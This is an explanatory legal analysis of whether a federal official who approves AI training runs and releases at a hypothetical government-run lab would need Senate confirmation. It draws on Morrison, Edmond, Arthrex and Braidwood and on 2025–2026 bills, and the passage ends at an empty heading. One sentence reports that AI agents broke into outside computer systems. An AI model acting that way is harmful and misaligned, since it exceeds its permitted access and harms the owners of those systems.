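# Who may finally approve training and release at a federal AI developer: principal and inferior officers under the Appointments Clause

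## The question and the law it turns on

The Appointments Clause of the United States Constitution (Article II, section 2, clause 2) governs how federal officers are appointed. The most powerful are principal officers, whom the President must nominate and the Senate must confirm. The rest are inferior officers, whom Congress may allow to be appointed without Senate confirmation. Litigants have disputed the line between the two in cases about military judges, patent judges and a panel of medical experts.

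The distinction between principal and inferior officers would also matter if the federal government took over a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models. At a private developer, executives or a board decide whether to start training a model and whether to release it, and the Appointments Clause does not apply to them. If the government ran the developer, some official would make the final decision on training and release. The legal question is who that official could be and whether the Senate would have to confirm them. No court has ruled on such an official, so any answer is an inference from cases about other kinds of work.

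If an official is improperly appointed, a court may block enforcement of the official's decisions. In the medical panel case, a federal district court in Texas concluded that the panel's members needed Senate confirmation and lacked it. The court barred the government from enforcing insurance coverage requirements based on the panel's recommendations against the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court reversed in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), finding that the members were inferior officers whom a department head could appoint.

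### What the Clause requires

Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates and, with the advice and consent of the Senate, appoints ambassadors, judges of the Supreme Court and all other "Officers of the United States" whose offices Congress creates by law, unless the Constitution provides for their appointment in another way. For inferior officers, Congress may instead "by Law vest" the appointment in the President alone, a court or the head of a department. If Congress passes no such law, even an inferior officer needs Senate confirmation. Congress also often chooses to require confirmation for inferior officers, so a Senate vote does not by itself make someone a principal officer.

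Most people on the federal payroll are employees rather than officers. Unlike an employee, an officer exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States", a phrase the Supreme Court has used for decades. An officer must also hold a continuing position established by law, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025).

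The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, the medical panel in *Braidwood*, consists of 16 volunteers who grade cancer screenings, preventive medicines and similar services. Before 2010 their grades were only advice, and the members were not officers. The Affordable Care Act then required most health insurers to cover, at no cost to the patient, any service that the Task Force had graded A or B. The members reviewed evidence and voted as before, but their votes now bound insurers, and both sides in the lawsuit accepted that this had made them officers. By the same reasoning, safety evaluators at a federal AI developer would probably be employees if they only reported test results and left the decision to someone else, but would probably be officers if a statute made a release depend on their signature.

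Principal officers include at least the heads of departments, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General. Under *Edmond v. United States* (1997), an officer is inferior if Senate-confirmed officers direct and supervise the officer's work at some level. Most of the later cases address the hard question of what counts as direction and supervision.

Department heads also matter because Congress can let them appoint inferior officers. Congress cannot give that power to the head of an agency inside a department. The Task Force sits within such an agency, whose director had picked its members for years. The Congressional Research Service explained that the Clause did not allow Congress to let that director appoint officers, and that the government won only because the Court read two older enactments as transferring the power to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Three justices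 dissented, finding the enactments too unclear to displace Senate confirmation. A statute for a federal AI developer could avoid that dispute by stating explicitly that the Secretary makes the appointments.

### Why the Senate confirms some officers and not others

Alexander Hamilton defended the Senate's role in appointments in two of the *Federalist* papers, the essays of 1787 and 1788 that argued for ratifying the Constitution. In No. 76 he wrote that the arrangement would promote "a judicious choice" of people for federal office, and he expected the Senate to check a President who favored friends and relations. In No. 77 he argued that the public would hold the President responsible for a bad nomination and the Senate for rejecting a good one. The Supreme Court has adopted both arguments and treats the Appointments Clause as a structural safeguard.

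The exception exists for convenience. The Constitutional Convention added it on September 15, 1787, in its last days. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court said the framers foresaw that offices would become numerous and that the government would sometimes have to replace people suddenly. Confirming every officer would then have been unworkable. The *Braidwood* majority made the same point about the present, when a slow confirmation can leave an office empty and hold up the President's execution of the laws.

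Both reasons matter for a federal AI developer. If a release went badly, the public would want to know which elected officials were accountable for appointing the person who approved it. If the developer's top post stayed vacant for months while the Senate deliberated, the developer would be unable to make decisions that might be urgent, including a decision to stop.

### Training runs and releases

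In a training run, computers process large amounts of data and adjust a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what the model produces. A large run uses many specialized chips for weeks or months. Whoever starts it can usually halt it, but the time and money already spent are lost.

A release makes the model available outside the developer in one of two ways. In a controlled release, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can restrict what customers do, change the model or close the service. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the weights. Others can then copy the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

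These differences affect what a superior can do after a subordinate has acted. A Secretary who learns of a controlled release a day late can still have the service switched off, although any harm done that day remains. If the weights were openly released, the Secretary can dismiss whoever approved the release, but the copies stay in circulation.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The federal government does not appear to have taken over any frontier developer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, December 1, 2026) describes a Congress still debating how to regulate private companies. The executive branch's measures are voluntary. In June, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to share models with the government before public release (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The Center for AI Standards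 and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates models, had no formal authorization from Congress when FedScoop reported on a draft bill that would provide it (*Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Its guidelines would be voluntary even under that draft.

On September 29 the President and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the companies still make the final decisions about their own models.

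Several bills would go further, but only the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, mentions a takeover. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would have the Secretary of Energy run a testing program for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part, hand over code, training data and weights on request, and not deploy a model while out of compliance. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. "Deploy" includes an open-source release but covers only access outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a model internally.

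The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, however, does not give anyone the power to approve or reject a particular model or training run. A developer that cooperated fully could release a system that had done badly in the tests, and could start a training run without approval, although starting one is among the activities that make a company a covered developer. One of the program's tasks is to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The Secretary would also have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing. The bill would therefore produce proposals for nationalization, but Congress would have to pass another law to carry one out and decide who was in charge.

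The sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. They met resistance from House Speaker Mike Johnson and from the President, who had dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) summarizes the emergency powers in two newer House bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers both training and release, but it is a power to stop a private company that would otherwise need no permission. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

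The proposal closest to a general approval requirement is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that it would pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and would then require federal approval before advanced systems were deployed. Companies would also need authorization to develop such models, according to Tom's Guide in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, assigns these powers to the new agency, advised by a board of experts, but names no official who would sign an approval. The bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were both in committee in November, according to Landes in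 *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework, not yet a bill, that would split the decisions differently. Congress would charter AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would charter smaller ones and manage federal testing. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

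*US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (news agency IANS, 2026) describes a proposal to make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a government-managed sovereign wealth fund. According to a congressional report, the measure could face constitutional challenges. Owning half the shares would give the government a large say in choosing a company's directors, but it would not determine who approves a release.

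None of these proposals is law. Bills this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers while Trump remains President. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

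Where these bills name a decision-maker, they name the Secretary of an existing department. This raises no formal appointment problem, because the Senate must confirm every such Secretary. But a Secretary of Energy or Commerce also runs a large department and could hardly judge every training run personally. If the government operated a developer itself, Congress would be under pressure to give those decisions to people with technical knowledge, either below the Secretary or outside the department. The Appointments Clause would limit how Congress could do so.

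### A federal AI laboratory under four arrangements

Suppose Congress takes over a frontier developer and turns it into a Federal AI Laboratory inside an executive department. A Secretary nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate heads the department. The laboratory trains frontier models, offers some of them through a service it controls, and occasionally considers publishing a model's weights. Congress could assign the final decision on these steps in at least four ways.

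- Arrangement A: an expert board decides. The Secretary appoints its members for fixed terms and can dismiss them only on grounds stated in the statute, such as neglect of duty. Lawyers call this for-cause protection. Once the board has voted for a training run or a release, neither the Secretary nor anyone else in the executive branch can review the vote.

- Arrangement B: a single Director decides. The Secretary appoints the Director and can dismiss him or her at will, that is, at any time and for any reason. The Director's approval takes effect at once, and the statute provides no step at which the Secretary looks at it first. The weights of a model could be public before the Secretary had heard of the decision.

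- Arrangement C: the Director decides, on the same terms of appointment and dismissal, but each approval takes effect only after a hold period, a fixed number of days. During that time the Secretary can reverse the decision or send it back. If the Secretary does nothing, the approval takes effect when the period ends.

- Arrangement D: the final decision lies with someone who has no confirmed superior, for example a White House coordinator whom the President appoints alone and who answers only to the President. The laboratory still belongs to the department, but on training and release its staff follow the coordinator and the Secretary has no authority to intervene. The coordinator's power over models would go well beyond the general policy role of the "AI czar" whom Trump announced in September 2026.

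## How courts tell an inferior officer from a principal one

The Supreme Court has used two approaches to tell inferior officers from principal ones. In 1988 it weighed several features of the office, including how much it covered and how long it would last. In 1997 it asked whether Senate-confirmed officers directed and supervised the officer's work. The Director of the Federal AI Laboratory would hold a permanent post with very large responsibilities, so the 1988 approach could easily make the Director a principal officer. Under the 1997 approach, enough supervision would make the Director an inferior officer, whom Congress could let the Secretary appoint.

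### The independent counsel

The older approach comes from the Supreme Court's *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), a case about a prosecutor called an independent counsel. Congress created the position in 1978 because it worried about conflicts of interest when the executive branch investigated its own senior officials. If the Attorney General found reasonable grounds to pursue an allegation, he had to ask a special three-judge court to appoint a counsel, and the court decided what the counsel could investigate. The Justice Department then had to suspend its own work on the matter, and the counsel took over its full powers to investigate and prosecute. The Attorney General could dismiss the counsel only for good cause or incapacity.

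In 1986 the special court appointed Alexia Morrison to investigate whether Theodore Olson, who had led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, had given false testimony to a House subcommittee. At her request, a grand jury subpoenaed Olson and two of his former colleagues. They argued that she was a principal officer, so her appointment was invalid without Senate confirmation. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to one.

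Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the line between the two kinds of officer was "far from clear", and he did not try to draw it exactly. He gave four reasons for placing Morrison on the inferior side:

- A higher executive officer could remove her. She made her own decisions, but the Attorney General's power to dismiss her showed that she was to some degree inferior to him in rank and authority.

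- Her duties were limited. She could investigate and prosecute certain federal crimes, but she made no policy for the government and had to follow Justice Department policy where possible.

- Her jurisdiction was limited. The statute covered only certain officials suspected of serious crimes, and she could act only within the scope that the special court had set.

- Her tenure was limited. She had no fixed end date, but her office existed for a single task and would close when she finished it.

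Rehnquist did not explain how much each factor weighed, or whether an officer had to satisfy all four to be inferior.

Much of this list would count against treating the laboratory's Director as an inferior officer. In arrangements B and C the Secretary could dismiss the Director at will, which is stronger control than the Attorney General had over Morrison. But the office would be permanent, and its work would continue for as long as the laboratory trained models. The Director would probably also make policy, since choosing which models' weights to publish affects who can use the government's most capable technology. A court that gave these points equal weight could find the Director a principal officer despite the Secretary's close supervision.

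A temporary official would fit the *Morrison* factors better. Congress could create an office that decides whether to release one named model and then closes. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Morrison's task was to investigate one man's testimony and any related crimes, and a court might not accept that publishing a frontier model's weights is a limited duty in the same sense.

### Scalia's objections

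Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, disputed every factor. He pointed out that the President can dismiss most principal officers at will, so being harder to dismiss than a Cabinet secretary could hardly make the counsel inferior. He added that if being removable for cause made someone inferior, the President would be inferior to Congress, which can impeach him.

Justice Scalia thought the claim about limited duties misdescribed Morrison's powers, because within her field she had the full powers of the Attorney General. Every officer except the President makes policy only within an assigned area, he argued, so her lack of wider policymaking authority was weak evidence that she was an inferior officer. She had also already served for more than two years, at least as long as many Cabinet members. A small jurisdiction does not make an officer inferior either, since the ambassador to Luxembourg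 is a principal officer. If dividing up responsibility were enough to make officers inferior, Congress could split the Attorney General's job among several lesser officials and take the choice of the country's chief law enforcement officer away from the President.

The same objection applies to AI. Congress could assign decisions on training runs to one official, on controlled releases to a second and on open weights to a third. Each would have a narrow field, but together they would control the laboratory as fully as a single Director. If narrowness made them inferior officers, Congress could avoid the confirmation requirement by dividing a Director's authority among several officials.

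Scalia started instead from the word "inferior". The 1785 edition of Samuel Johnson's dictionary gave it two meanings: lower in rank or value, and subordinate. Scalia argued that the second was the natural meaning in a document setting out the structure of a government. Article III uses the word this way in "inferior Courts", which are subordinate to the Supreme Court. On this reading Morrison was a principal officer, because nobody in the executive branch could tell her what to do.

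Scalia also wrote that although an officer must be subordinate to be inferior, even an officer who reports to a department head can be a principal officer. He cited James Madison's remark at the Constitutional Convention about "Superior Officers below Heads of Departments". This qualification about subordinates later became important. Scalia did not say which subordinates would be principal officers, and did not need to, because he thought Morrison was not subordinate at all.

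### The Coast Guard judges

Nine years later, Scalia's majority opinion in *Edmond v. United States* made supervision central to the test. The case concerned two civilian judges on the Coast Guard Court of Criminal Appeals, which hears appeals from courts martial, the military's trial courts. The General Counsel of the Department of Transportation, which then included the Coast Guard, had assigned them to the court. He also served as the Coast Guard's Judge Advocate General, its senior legal officer.

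These assignments were seriously defective because the judges were officers and the General Counsel was not a department head, so Congress could not have given him the power to appoint them. While a related case was before the Supreme Court, Baum asked the Secretary of Transportation for a new appointment. On January 15, 1993, the Secretary signed a memorandum adopting the General Counsel's assignments "as judicial appointments of my own".

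The outcome for defendants depended on whether the judges had affirmed their convictions before or after the memorandum. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the judges had affirmed the conviction before it, and the Supreme Court held that the defendant was entitled to a new hearing before a properly appointed panel. *Edmond* involved six convictions affirmed after the memorandum. The defendants argued that the Secretary had no statutory power to appoint the judges, and that the judges were principal officers, whom the Secretary could not validly appoint.

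The Supreme Court rejected the statutory argument because a general law allowed the Secretary to "appoint and fix the pay of officers and employees" of the department. The Secretary might therefore be able to appoint the Director of a federal AI laboratory even if the laboratory's statute did not mention the Director by title, although an express provision would be safer.

On the constitutional question, Scalia wrote that whether someone is an inferior officer generally depends on whether he has a superior. It isn't enough that another officer outranks him or has a bigger job. The Court defined inferior officers as those whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by others whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed. Scalia found support in the first laws Congress passed on the subject. The 1789 law creating the Department of Foreign Affairs called the Secretary a "principal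 officer" and his chief clerk an "inferior officer".

The judges did not meet two of the *Morrison* factors. Their tenure was not limited to a single task, because they sat on a permanent court and heard many cases. Their jurisdiction was not limited, as Morrison's had been, to particular people and crimes chosen in advance. The Court accepted both points but still held that the judges were inferior officers, explaining that its earlier cases had not set out an exclusive test. A permanent Director responsible for every model the laboratory trained would therefore not be a principal officer merely because of those two features.

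### How two superiors shared the supervision

No single official had complete control over the judges. The Judge Advocate General made the court's rules of procedure and met with his counterparts in the other services to set policy on reviewing courts-martial. He could also remove a judge from the court without giving a reason, which the Court described as a strong means of control. But he could not try to influence the outcome of a case, by threatening removal or otherwise, and he could not reverse a decision.

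The power to reverse belonged to the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which is part of the executive branch despite its name. It had to review a decision if the sentence was death or if the Judge Advocate General ordered a review, and could choose to hear other cases at a defendant's request. It could correct errors of law, but it could not reweigh the facts if there was some competent evidence for each element of the offense.

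Scalia did not think this restriction made the judges principal officers, because their rulings could become the government's final decision only if other executive officers permitted it. According to the oral argument transcript in *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the government's lawyer, Malcolm Stewart, had said that the judges were also bound by the higher court's earlier rulings, which made them subordinate in every case, not only in those it chose to hear.

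A federal AI laboratory could divide supervision in the same way. A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary might write the safety rules for training and have the power to dismiss the Director, while another Senate-confirmed officer reviewed individual releases. *Edmond* does not require one person to do both, or require the supervisor to be the head of the department. The General Counsel who supervised the Coast Guard judges was a Senate-confirmed officer ranked below the Secretary.

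Of the laboratory's four arrangements, C is the closest to *Edmond*, because it combines dismissal at will with a chance to reverse an approval. Arrangement B allows only dismissal. The *Edmond* Court did not have to decide whether dismissal alone would be enough, because the judges in that case were subject to both kinds of control.

### Whether an important decision needs a principal officer

Someone challenging a release by the federal laboratory could argue that whoever decides to train or publish one of the world's most capable AI models must be a principal officer, however closely the Secretary supervises them, because the decision could affect millions of people. The argument is strongest for an open-weights release, which is irreversible.

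The defendants in *Edmond* made a similar argument about the Coast Guard judges. The judges reviewed the most serious military sentences, including death, dishonorable discharge and confinement for a year or more. They could also reconsider the facts, which most appellate judges cannot do. At oral argument, the defendants' lawyer said the judges also had "practical finality" because the higher court agreed to hear less than 4 percent of the cases in which review was discretionary.

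Later in Stewart's argument for the government, one Justice expressed more concern about what the judges' superiors could do to them than about what the judges could do to those below them. (The transcript does not identify the Justices who asked questions.) Stewart then confirmed that the Judge Advocate General could send any case to the higher court for mandatory review. The low rate of review therefore showed only that the superiors rarely used their power.

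The government had argued that the judges' narrow class of cases supported treating them as inferior officers. A Justice asked why that mattered, and whether an ambassador to a tiny country was not still a principal officer. Stewart answered that the Constitution names ambassadors specifically, but conceded that a narrow jurisdiction did not settle the question. If a principal officer can hold a small job, the size of a job is a poor guide to whether its holder is a principal officer.

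The Court rejected the argument that the judges were principal officers because their work was important, and it gave two reasons. First, the judges did exercise significant authority, but so did other officers whom the Court had already held to be inferior. Significant authority separates officers from employees, so it cannot also separate principal officers from inferior ones. Second, Scalia wrote that if the framers had meant to distinguish officers by the magnitude of their responsibilities, they might have used the phrase "lesser officer".

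*United States v. Eaton* (1898), which Rehnquist cited in *Morrison*, also counts against treating importance as decisive. A vice-consul had temporarily taken over the work of a consul, an office that the Appointments Clause mentions by name. The Court held that he remained an inferior officer even though he was doing a principal officer's work for a limited time. But the decision relied on the assignment being temporary, so it would be of little help to a permanent Director.

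The death sentences are the best comparison for AI, since an execution is as irreversible as any release of weights. They show that an inferior officer can take part in a decision with permanent consequences. But the Coast Guard judges never made the final decision on an execution, because the higher court had to review every death sentence they affirmed. The comparison therefore supports arrangement C much more strongly than arrangement B. Arrangement C would be even closer to *Edmond* if the statute required the Secretary to review every open-weights release and left review of other decisions to the Secretary's discretion.

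The Court has not treated the scale of a decision's effects as decisive either, though a challenger could point out that a death sentence concerns one defendant while a frontier model may affect a whole country. The medical panel in *Braidwood* could bind insurers nationwide, and the Court held that its members were inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could dismiss them and block their recommendations. But the panel's decisions were reversible, and no case before the Court has combined nationwide effects with a decision that nobody could undo.

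### Souter's reservation

The judicial support for weighing importance comes mainly from Justice David Souter's separate opinion in *Edmond*. He agreed that the Coast Guard judges were inferior officers and that an inferior officer must have a superior, but he thought that having a superior was not enough. He quoted Scalia's *Morrison* dissent, which had made the same point, against Scalia's majority opinion in *Edmond*.

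Souter's example was the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court. The Solicitor General is a subordinate because the statute makes him an assistant to the Attorney General, but Souter thought he "may well be a principal officer." Souter noted that the *Morrison* Court, after finding that the Attorney General could remove the independent counsel, also weighed the counsel's duties, jurisdiction and tenure.

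He wanted "a detailed look at the powers and duties" of the office, followed by a judgment on whether the reasons for inferior status outweighed the reasons against it. He offered no single rule to replace the majority's. He had assessed military appellate judges this way in an earlier case, *Weiss v. United States*, and concluded that they were inferior officers. So even the Justice most willing to consider an office's importance did not think that power over death sentences made these judges principal officers.

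Souter's approach would probably leave the Director's status uncertain in every arrangement. A court could treat the potential harm from a bad release, the permanence of open weights and the Director's influence on national policy as signs of a principal officer. It could treat the Secretary's power of dismissal, any hold period and the fact that the Director runs only one organization as signs of an inferior one. Souter gave no method for weighing these factors, so Congress could not be sure that the Secretary's appointment of a Director would survive a challenge. A court might rule against the appointment after the laboratory had already trained and released several models.

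A challenger could also use some of the wording in the *Edmond* majority opinion. Scalia qualified his definition with "generally speaking", which leaves room for exceptions. He also wrote that the Appointments Clause was meant to preserve political accountability for "important government assignments", from which a challenger could infer that the most important assignments always belong to Senate-confirmed officers. In context, however, Scalia was explaining why supervision matters. If a confirmed officer directs the work, the public can hold that officer and the President responsible for it. A Secretary who could have stopped a dangerous release but did not would be accountable in this way.

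### How secure the supervision test is

The supervision test has prevailed. Every Justice except Souter, who wrote separately, joined the *Edmond* opinion in full. In *Braidwood*, six Justices called the test the governing principle. They also quoted Scalia's dissent in *Morrison* to explain that department heads can appoint subordinates who remain in a chain of command under the President. The Court now relies on his argument, which lost in 1988, that "inferior" means "subordinate."

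The size of an officer's power still has some effect under the current test. The *Braidwood* majority, using language from the Court's 2021 decision on patent judges, asked how much power an officer "exercises free from control by a superior". A Director with enormous authority could be an inferior officer if the Secretary controlled its use. If the Secretary did not control part of that authority, the Director's status as an inferior officer would be harder to defend the more important that part was. A judge worried about an irreversible release might also require stronger proof that the Secretary's supervision was real. This would take importance into account without adopting Souter's approach, but it is a prediction, and no court has announced it as a rule.

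Some Justices have been uneasy about the test's vagueness. At the March 2021 argument in the patent judges' case, quoted in Oyez's *United States v. Arthrex Inc*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked what advantage there would be in keeping *Edmond*, given that some of her colleagues disliked amorphous concepts. Justice Clarence Thomas said the lawyers' version of the test seemed to be "almost a totality of the circumstances". They objected that *Edmond* listed several kinds of supervision without stating which were essential. Neither suggested in those remarks that courts should return to measuring the importance of the job.

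The Court then ruled five to four against an arrangement that had given patent judges unreviewable authority (SCOTUSblog, *United States v. Arthrex Inc*). Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before held it unconstitutional for Congress to let a department head appoint a federal officer (*United States v. Arthrex, Inc.*, 2021). The majority based its holding on the lack of review by a superior, not on the importance of patents. In *Braidwood*, the challengers could not identify any executive officer whom a court had deemed principal despite being removable at will by someone other than the President.

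A lower court would therefore probably reject the claim that frontier AI decisions always require a principal officer, at least for a Director in arrangement C. The Supreme Court could still create an exception. It has never classified a closely supervised official whose single approval could cause permanent harm across the country, and both Scalia in 1988 and Souter in 1997 left open the possibility that an officer with a superior could still be a principal officer. Congress could remove this risk by requiring Senate confirmation for the Director, though the appointment would then take longer.

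## Arthrex and decisions that no confirmed officer can review

The Coast Guard judges in *Edmond* had one superior who could remove them from the court and another who could reverse their decisions. *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021) concerned patent judges whose superiors could influence them in many ways but could not reverse their decisions. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that these judges could not make the executive branch's final decision on whether a patent was valid. Arrangement A would let a protected expert board make the final decision on releasing a model, and would probably violate the Appointments Clause for the same reason.

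### How the patent judges decided cases

The Patent and Trademark Office is an agency inside the Department of Commerce. Its Director, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, holds all of the office's powers by statute. In 2011 Congress created the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the office that could, among other things, reconsider patents the office had already granted. The Director and three other senior officials sit on the Board, but nearly all its members are administrative patent judges, who numbered more than 200 at the time of the case. The Secretary of Commerce appointed these judges after consulting the Director, and the Senate did not confirm them.

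The dispute was about a procedure called inter partes review, which worked as follows:

1. Anyone except the patent's owner could ask the office to reconsider a patent. The Director could open a review only if the challenger was reasonably likely to win on at least one of the patent's claims, the statements that define what the patent covers. The Director had delegated this decision to the Board.

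2. The Director assigned at least three Board members to the case, usually three patent judges. The two sides argued before them much as they would in a civil lawsuit, and the panel had to issue a written decision within 12 to 18 months.

3. The losing side could ask for a rehearing, but under the statute only the Board itself could grant one.

4. The losing side could then appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which is outside the executive branch. The Director could appear there to defend the Board's decision or to disown it.

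5. Once the time for appeals had passed, the Director had to publish a certificate that canceled the claims the panel had found invalid and confirmed the others. The Director had no choice about this, even if he thought the panel was wrong.

The judges also had job protection. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, most could be dismissed only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", the ordinary civil service rule. A few senior judges came under a different rule, but none sat on the panel in this case.

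Arthrex, which develops devices for orthopedic surgery, obtained a patent in 2015 on a way of reattaching soft tissue to bone without tying a knot. It accused a competitor, Smith & Nephew, of infringing the patent. Three patent judges on the Board decided that the patent was invalid because an earlier patent application had already disclosed the invention. On appeal, Arthrex argued for the first time that the judges were principal officers, so the Secretary could not validly appoint them.

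The Federal Circuit agreed in 2019. It tried to solve the problem by striking down the judges' job protection, so that the Secretary could dismiss them at will, and ordered a new hearing before a different panel. Arthrex, Smith & Nephew and the government were all unhappy with the result and asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

### Why influence over the judges was not enough

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, found that the patent judges had only half the supervision that the Coast Guard judges had. The Director set the patent judges' pay, wrote the rules of procedure, issued guidance on patent law and decided which past decisions future panels had to follow. But he could not change a panel's decision, and the power to decide whether patents were valid was what made the judges officers. Roberts wrote that the chain of command ran from the judges to the Director,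 because the Director had to publish whatever certificate the panel's decision required.

The government replied that the Director could usually get the result he wanted by other means. He could assign judges likely to agree with him. If they ruled against him anyway, he could add members to the panel and have it rehear the case, or convene a new panel that included himself. The Department of Justice described a standing panel of this kind, the Precedential Opinion Panel, which normally consisted of the Director, the Commissioner for Patents and the chief patent judge. The Director reserved the right to change its membership at any time.

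Roberts answered that this was "not the solution" but "the problem." Congress had prohibited the Director from reviewing decisions, and the government was describing ways for him to get around the prohibition without taking responsibility for the outcome. The parties would get neither an impartial decision from experts nor an open decision from a politically accountable official, and the public would not know whom to blame.

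The majority took the same view of the government's claim that the Director could undo the decision to open a review if he heard that an unfavorable ruling was coming. This would work only if he acted before the panel issued its final decision, and it would again leave unclear who had decided the case.

The Director's power over policy was more open, but it mostly affected other cases. Under the office's procedures, a Board decision bound only its parties unless the Director designated it as precedent. He could therefore keep a decision he disliked from influencing later panels, and he could issue guidance instructing them to decide differently, but neither step would have restored Arthrex's patent.

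The majority was willing to assume that the Director could keep a judge off future panels without giving a reason, but that would still leave the judge's last decision in force. The Secretary could remove a judge from federal service only for cause, and the Court did not think this threat gave the Secretary meaningful control.

The right of appeal to the Federal Circuit did not make the patent judges inferior officers either. Their work resembled a court's, but they were exercising executive power, for which the President is responsible, so their supervision had to come from within the executive branch. The court that reviewed the Coast Guard judges met this condition because it was an executive tribunal. The Supreme Court repeated in a footnote in *Braidwood* that review by an ordinary federal court does not make someone an inferior officer. Congress therefore could not make up for a lack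 of supervision at a federal AI laboratory by allowing opponents of a release to sue.

### The historical argument

Roberts argued that confirmed officers had been able to correct their subordinates' decisions since the country's first years. In 1792 Alexander Hamilton, then Secretary of the Treasury, told customs officials that his power to superintend them implied "a right to judge and direct". A 1789 law allowed appeals from the Treasury's auditors to the Comptroller, a more senior official whom the Senate confirmed. In *Barnard v. Ashley* (1856) the Supreme Court held that the head of the General Land Office could review his subordinates' decisions on claims to public land, although Congress had not mentioned such a power. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies today, lets agency heads review their subordinates' decisions. At oral argument the government's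 lawyer conceded that such review was the norm.

Patents had mostly followed the same pattern. Under a 1790 law, three of President Washington's senior officials, including Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson, personally decided which inventions deserved a patent. Jefferson complained that he lacked the time to do this properly and had been forced to give "uninformed opinions". A Secretary who had to judge each frontier model personally might well have the same complaint. Congress dropped this arrangement after three years and had patents issued without examination. When Congress restored examination in 1836, it put a Senate-confirmed Commissioner in control, and the Commissioner later heard appeals from the predecessors of today's patent judges.

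The record of review by confirmed officers has gaps. From 1927, a board within the Patent Office decided applications without any formal appeal to the Commissioner. The majority answered that Senate-confirmed judges could review the board's decisions, and that their court was part of the executive branch until 1958. The Commissioner also seems to have kept ultimate authority over whether a patent was granted.

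The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals and its Postal Service counterpart were harder to explain, because no confirmed officer reviews their decisions in disputes between agencies and contractors. Roberts admitted that they were perhaps the closest match to the patent judges, but Congress had created both boards in 2006, too recently to show a tradition. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Preserves Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2021) warned that *Arthrex* might lead to challenges against them.

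The history is good evidence that review by a confirmed officer was normal. It is weaker evidence that the Constitution always required such review, since Congress could have provided for it for practical reasons. Most of the examples also involve officials who decided individual claims to land, money or patents.

### The holding and its limits

The Court held that the patent judges' unreviewable authority in inter partes review was incompatible with their appointment by the Secretary. Roberts wrote, "Only an officer properly appointed to a principal office may issue a final decision" that binds the executive branch in such a proceeding. The Court did not say whether the judges were principal officers with the wrong kind of appointment or inferior officers with too much power, which Roberts called two descriptions of the same violation.

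The majority then limited its ruling. Following *Edmond*, it said it was not setting out an exclusive test for distinguishing principal from inferior officers. It also said it was not addressing "supervision outside the context of adjudication", meaning outside proceedings in which officials decide individual cases. It observed that inferior officers often make decisions that leave the executive branch free to choose how to use its power. The patent judges' decisions left no such freedom, because the Director had to cancel the patent.

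The part of the opinion on the remedy, which only four Justices joined in full, added that the case concerned only inter partes review, not the Board's other work, such as its part in examining new patent applications. It also said that the Director did not have to review every decision, as long as he had the discretion to do so.

These limits matter because a vote on releasing an AI model is not a typical adjudication. The Congressional Research Service was unsure whether the rule covered even agency decisions that settle individual claims without a trial-like hearing. It gave the example of the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council, which takes the agency's final action in certain benefits disputes.

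### Thomas's dissent and the majority's replies

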